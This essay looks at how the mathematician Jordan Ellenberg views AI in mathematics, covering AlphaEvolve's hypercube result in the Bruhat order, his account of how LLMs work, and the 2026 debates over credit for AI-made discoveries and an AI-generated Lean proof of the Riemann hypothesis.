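Within months, Ellenberg had a result from AlphaEvolve that met his own benchmark. Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 as the successor to FunSearch. It uses stronger LLMs than FunSearch to evolve longer programs, and it needs thousands of attempts rather than millions, which Davis thought a remarkable improvement. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them and matched it on 36.

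Ellenberg's question was about permutations, the possible orders of a deck of n cards. The disorder of a permutation is the number of pairs of cards in the wrong order. One permutation lies below another if you can turn the first into the second by swapping two cards at a time, with every swap increasing the disorder. Mathematicians call this the Bruhat order. An interval consists of a lower permutation, an upper one and every permutation between them.

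Most large intervals have a complicated structure, but some have the shape of a hypercube, an ordinary cube extended to more dimensions. Each corner of a four-dimensional hypercube corresponds to four independent yes-or-no choices, and going up means changing a no to a yes. Small cases suggest that hypercubes don't get very large. With seven cards, 313,063 intervals have a top and bottom that differ in disorder by 9, but only 64 of them are hypercubes, and no taller interval is a hypercube.

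*Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) began as a search for pairs of permutations with a large d-invariant, a number that measures how complicated the interval between them is. If the interval is a hypercube, the d-invariant is its dimension. The team could construct pairs with a value of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n, and wanted to know whether anyone could do better.

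They tried the public FunSearch first. For about $10 in total, it found programs that, after they had corrected one by hand, gave 2n − 5 for every n they checked, which was no improvement. In October 2025 Ellenberg asked Adam Zsolt Wagner, a co-author of PatternBoost then at Google DeepMind, to try AlphaEvolve. The evaluator averaged each program's results over every n from 10 to 50, so that a trick for one size would barely raise the score. The prompt included the existing record and a request for a general construction, and ended with "You got this! I believe in you!!!"

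After several hours the values were still growing like 2n, but by the next morning they were growing faster. The run had tested between 3,000 and 5,000 programs, and the LLM calls would have cost about $70 at public prices.

| Number of cards, n | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier construction, 2n − 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 60 | 124 |
| AlphaEvolve's pattern | 4 | 12 | 32 | 80 | 192 |

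The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. Williamson (2026), in *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?*, credits Ellenberg with noticing that the program becomes simple when n is a power of 2. In that case it numbers the positions from 0, writes each number in binary and reverses the digits. With eight cards, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The lower permutation is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the upper one is the same list backwards.

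The authors had already found this pair for eight cards but had not seen the rule in it. AlphaEvolve nearly lost it too. Earlier programs in the run had produced the same permutations but did badly when n was not a power of 2, so they scored poorly and died out. A later program produced the pattern again and handled every n.

### From the pattern to a proof

AlphaEvolve had shown only that the rule worked for the sizes tested. The authors already suspected that large d-invariants were related to hypercubes, and for 8 and 16 cards they computed a polynomial that exactly matched the one for a hypercube. To prove it for every power of 2, they needed to know which permutations lie in the interval.

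For example, a permutation of four cards can be drawn as four dots in a 4 × 4 grid, with one dot in each row and each column. The interval consists of the permutations with one dot in each 2 × 2 quarter of the grid. In these permutations, each half of the grid (left, right, top and bottom) contains two dots, which either rise or fall from left to right. These four choices are independent and together determine the permutation, so the interval contains 2⁴ = 16 permutations, one for each corner of a four-dimensional hypercube.

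For n = 2ᵐ cards, the mathematicians cut the grid into equal rectangles of n cells, in every way that gives sides that are powers of 2, and required one dot in each rectangle. Joining neighboring rectangles in pairs gives m × 2ᵐ⁻¹ choices between rising and falling. They proved that reversing any choice leaves the others unchanged, that each combination of choices corresponds to exactly one permutation, and that the Bruhat order matches the order of the choices. The interval is therefore a hypercube of dimension m × 2ᵐ⁻¹ for every m.

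A hypercube cannot have more corners than there are permutations, so its dimension must be below m × 2ᵐ. The new hypercube therefore has at least half the largest possible dimension. Libedinsky (2026), in *A Massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat Order, Found by AI*, calls the size essentially optimal, which is accurate to within a factor of two.

The permutations were already known to specialists in numerical methods, who use them to spread sample points evenly over a square, for instance in mathematical finance. The authors searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found no reference to that work, but did find references to reversing binary digits, a standard trick in programming. The connection with the Bruhat order was new, and people made it after the run was over.

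People also chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and the hints, found the rule in the code and proved the theorem. AlphaEvolve produced the program that contained the rule. The paper does not specify what each of its five authors contributed to the proof, but it acknowledges "essential contributions" from Wagner, who could not be a co-author "for technical reasons". Williamson's slides credit the theorem to Wagner and the five authors.

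Williamson knew of no other case in which AlphaEvolve had solved a problem for general n, although the paper cites earlier examples that extend to infinitely many sizes. On the scale Ellenberg drew up in 2024, this was the highest level apart from the joke ones. The problem was also the "easy" kind he had wanted, with little earlier work to compete against. In 2023 he had stressed how much he learned from reading FunSearch's solutions. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues write that small improvements on existing records are typically hard to interpret. They give the 512-member cap set as an example and say there may be no satisfying explanation of why it is so large.

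## What he said in 2026: tools, questions and the future of mathematicians

By January 2026, an AI system had supplied the pattern behind one of Ellenberg's theorems. He still called AI a tool in PBS's *The Hidden Math Behind Everything with Jordan Ellenberg*, an interview with the astrophysicist Hakeem Oluseyi released in August. PBS does not say when the interview was recorded, so he may have spoken before May, when the first of the year's major AI results came out.

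### How he explains LLMs

Ellenberg told Oluseyi that an LLM predicts the next word using an immensely complicated function. To find such a function, a company starts with a fairly random one and tests it on trillions of words. It then adjusts one parameter slightly, keeps the change if the predictions improve, and repeats this millions or billions of times.

He then named the method, gradient descent, which is more efficient than the trial and error he had described. A large model has billions of parameters, so testing changes to them one at a time would take far too long. The gradient shows how to change all of them at once to reduce the error. With a single parameter a and an error of (a − 3)², the gradient is 2(a − 3). At a = 0 this equals −6, so the error falls as a increases. Increasing a by a tenth of the gradient's size at each step takes it to 0.6, then to 1.08, and the steps shrink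 as a approaches 3.

Ellenberg described the aim as getting the failure rate down toward zero. That is impossible when predicting language, for a reason he gave when he returned to Claude Shannon's 1948 text model. After the letters A and N, he said, the word might be "ant", "and" or "angry", but the next letter is probably not B. Even a model that gives every continuation exactly the right probability will often guess wrong. He said people once tried hard to write down the rules of English as if they were the laws of geometry, but the probabilistic approach completely superseded that project.

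Inside an LLM, every word corresponds to a point in a space with perhaps a few hundred or a thousand dimensions. Ellenberg traced the idea to psychologists of the 1950s, who asked volunteers how similar various adjectives were. The psychologists then placed similar adjectives close together on maps, which had two dimensions because they had to fit on paper.

Familiar geometry still works in the larger spaces, and he gave correlation as an example. Subtracting each list's average from the lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, 4, 7 gives −1, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 2. As arrows in three-dimensional space, these are 30 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle, about 0.87, is the correlation between the lists. Uncorrelated lists give a right angle. The same formula works in a thousand dimensions for lists of a thousand numbers, and programmers often use such angles to measure how close two words are.

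Ellenberg said that training on text alone gives something like the average of all human language, and that companies then adjust the model according to people's reactions so that it talks like a helpful assistant rather than like the comments on Reddit. He left out another kind of training that matters a great deal for mathematics. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the company reinforces whatever led to correct answers, so the model can learn from solutions that no person wrote. AlphaProof learned from Lean in much this way.

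His most important remark about the process was that "nobody knows why that works" and that, in some sense, it shouldn't. He did not ask whether LLMs reason or only match patterns, and his account leaves the question open. Next-word prediction is only the task, and a function might perform it by matching patterns or in other ways. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorize, so a function that reliably completes their products must do something equivalent to multiplying. On the other hand, the network in Ellenberg's 2024 slides beat chance on the Möbius function mostly by spotting multiples of 4. Training can produce either kind of function, and one has to look at the results to find out which.

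### The telescope

When Oluseyi asked whether AI would ever make new discoveries, Ellenberg said, "to be a little bit salty about it", that this was already true 30 years ago, and that mathematicians have always had computational tools that help them discover things. He asked whether a telescope makes its own discoveries about the cosmos, and Oluseyi agreed that it doesn't. Ellenberg called AI at the moment "a very capable tool, but a tool", but added, "Who knows what the future will bring?"

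Oluseyi then raised a harder case, in which physicists ask an AI where mass comes from and it predicts the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass. Ellenberg would credit that discovery to the people who asked the question. Oluseyi concluded that an autonomous AI would have to pose its own questions and answer them. The reply, "I mean, that would be a start," is almost certainly Ellenberg's. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Oluseyi then remarks that his guest has called this only the beginning.

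The telescope comparison fits FunSearch and AlphaEvolve well. A telescope produces an image, and an astronomer has to recognize what is in it, just as people recognized the symmetry in one program and the reversed binary digits in another. The comparison doesn't suit the Higgs case, because there the AI would provide the explanation itself.

Mathematicians don't credit the questioner, either. Wiles gets the credit for proving the theorem that Fermat stated. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems and offered prizes for solutions to many of them, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Under Ellenberg's rule, Erdős himself would have earned those prizes, because he asked the questions.

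Machines can pose questions too. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that produced conjectures about networks, and several mathematicians, including Erdős, thought some of the conjectures were worth working on. So Ellenberg was right to call posing questions only a start, but he did not say what else an AI would need to do before he would credit it with a discovery.

### Who asked, and who had the idea

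The results of 2026 provide real cases on which to try his rule. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, since most points have four neighbors one unit away and each pair uses two points. A finer grid gives more. If one unit equals five grid steps, most points in a large grid have twelve such neighbors, four in straight directions and eight in slanted ones, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives about 6n pairs. Other spacings raise the multiple of n further, but very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In his conjecture, for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent, such as n¹·⁰¹, once n is large enough.

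An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, it used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". People improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Erdős posed the question and people developed the model's idea, but if a person had come up with that idea, everyone would have called that person the discoverer.

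People who ask AI questions may not understand the answers. In December 2025 Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, and Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress if told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make the problem seem easier. Price would have one chatbot propose a solution and a fresh one check it, and repeat this until a solution looked workable. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians who do. One of their solutions led to a paper with Terence Tao and others.

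The questioner contributed even less when a Google DeepMind team ran an AI agent on 353 open Erdős problems. The agent solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. Supplying the list of problems is not enough to credit people with those nine discoveries.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better case for Ellenberg. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. Below a million, for instance, the estimate gives 78,628 and the true number is 78,498. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the 377 results OpenAI had released in October, most of them from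 a single prompt. Someone who steers a machine for months is much more like an astronomer at a telescope. But Ellenberg's rule depends only on who asked the question, so it treats months of work and a single prompt the same way.

Gowers's experience is also hard to fit with the rule. Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) quotes his judgment that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found, in under two hours, a result worthy of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He still saw value in struggling with a problem, but he predicted that the era of having one's name "forever associated with a particular theorem" may be close to its end, a passage that also appears in Dahlgren's *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*. If asking were enough to make a discovery one's own, people could still attach their names to theorems by asking an AI for them. Gowers's prediction makes sense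 only if guiding an AI to a theorem earns a person much less credit than proving it.

### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and he published no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. About a year earlier, Ellenberg had told the mathematics YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown that a huge Lean proof would be "not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" and said, "I just don't care that that exists." Cutts (2026) quotes the remark in *AI is turning math into a science* and explains it by the view that the point of a proof is to produce understanding.

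Cutts estimates that reading the code would take more than 13 working years. But people don't have to read it to know that it is right, because a fairly short program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof, and that two tools confirmed that it proves the intended statement. Cutts argues that anyone who accepts Lean as a reliable way to verify proofs has to accept this one.

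The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede have since defended a position like Ellenberg's. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* defines a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. But Ellenberg told Oluseyi that proving a theorem means showing that it follows from the starting assumptions by logical deduction, and Alpöge's code does that. His earlier remark is more convincing as a statement of what he values in a proof than as a definition of one.

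It goes too far even as a statement of values. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Ellenberg told Oluseyi that a theorem whose assumptions fail is like a good recipe when you don't have one of the ingredients. The Lean proof supplies that ingredient for all of those theorems at once, even if nobody understands it.

Understanding can also come after a proof. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. People found the proof difficult to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent weeks studying it with colleagues and with GPT-6 Astra, and then gave talks explaining it, according to a Scott Aaronson post republished by Planet Musings (2026). The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs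 and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. This goal includes the understanding Ellenberg cares about but doesn't make it a condition for calling something a proof.

### What is left for people

Ellenberg had a better argument for the place of mathematicians, based on choice. For centuries people took Euclid's axioms as undeniable truths. One of these is that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point off it. In the 1820s János Bolyai developed a geometry in which this is false. With several sets of axioms available, mathematicians can use logic to find what follows from each, but not to choose which deserves study.

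Ellenberg said mathematicians decide what is worth studying partly by looking at nature. Riemann's geometry is worth studying partly because Einstein found that spacetime has that kind of structure. Mathematicians also follow their own sense of what is interesting. He pointed to a book by Richard Dedekind whose title he translated as *What Are Numbers and What Should They Be?* Mathematicians use the word "should" because they have human values, he said, though most people don't think they ever use it.

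Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, sees a similar gap in current models. He said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that he tries to solve a problem as part of a broader program, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas."

Bubeck was describing the models of June 2026, and later ones may well propose research programs that experts find attractive. People would still have to decide whether they cared about the answers. This argument is stronger than the telescope comparison because it doesn't depend on any limit to what AI can do. Ellenberg took a similar position in 2021 on who should draw electoral districts.

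That leaves open how much work will remain, though. Ellenberg again predicted that people would reclassify whatever machines take over, this time as "computation or instrumentation or engineering", and move on to new things they would call science. The reclassification is already happening. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying, since "there is no point anymore" once AI can do it. It is less certain that people will find new things to move on to. The physicist Matt Strassler wrote in an October post, also on Planet Musings, that in the long run human experts may have nothing to do except interpret AI results for other people. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) are more hopeful in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want the profession to care less about who owns a result and more about understanding, judgment and communication,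 and to rely more on talks and oral examinations in hiring.

Oluseyi also asked whether AI could slow science down. Ellenberg imagined "one dark future" in which some kinds of problems become too easy to solve, and people forget about the hard ones because they like what is easy. He did not think this was the most likely outcome. The Erdős problems partly fit his worry, because most of them are in areas where LLMs do well, and AI companies adopted them as a benchmark after Thomas Bloom collected them on a website. But AI went on to solve very hard problems too, and now there are too few readers. Bloom complains of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read, and Strassler doubts that the world has enough experts to check and summarize what OpenAI released in October.

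Ellenberg said he couldn't make himself believe in a "lazy-brained future", because people will always find things to think deeply about and care about. He based this partly on the students he sees every day, who aren't typical because they chose to go to university. Wouter van Doorn is better evidence. He works in customer service, contributes heavily to Bloom's website, and says he doesn't "hold a candle to current AI systems" in mathematics. He carries on anyway, simplifying and generalizing what ChatGPT finds, and compares himself to a person who plays the piano for pleasure and has no reason to hire a machine that plays it better. But van Doorn has another job, and Ellenberg predicted only that people would go on thinking about mathematics, not that anyone would pay them to do it.
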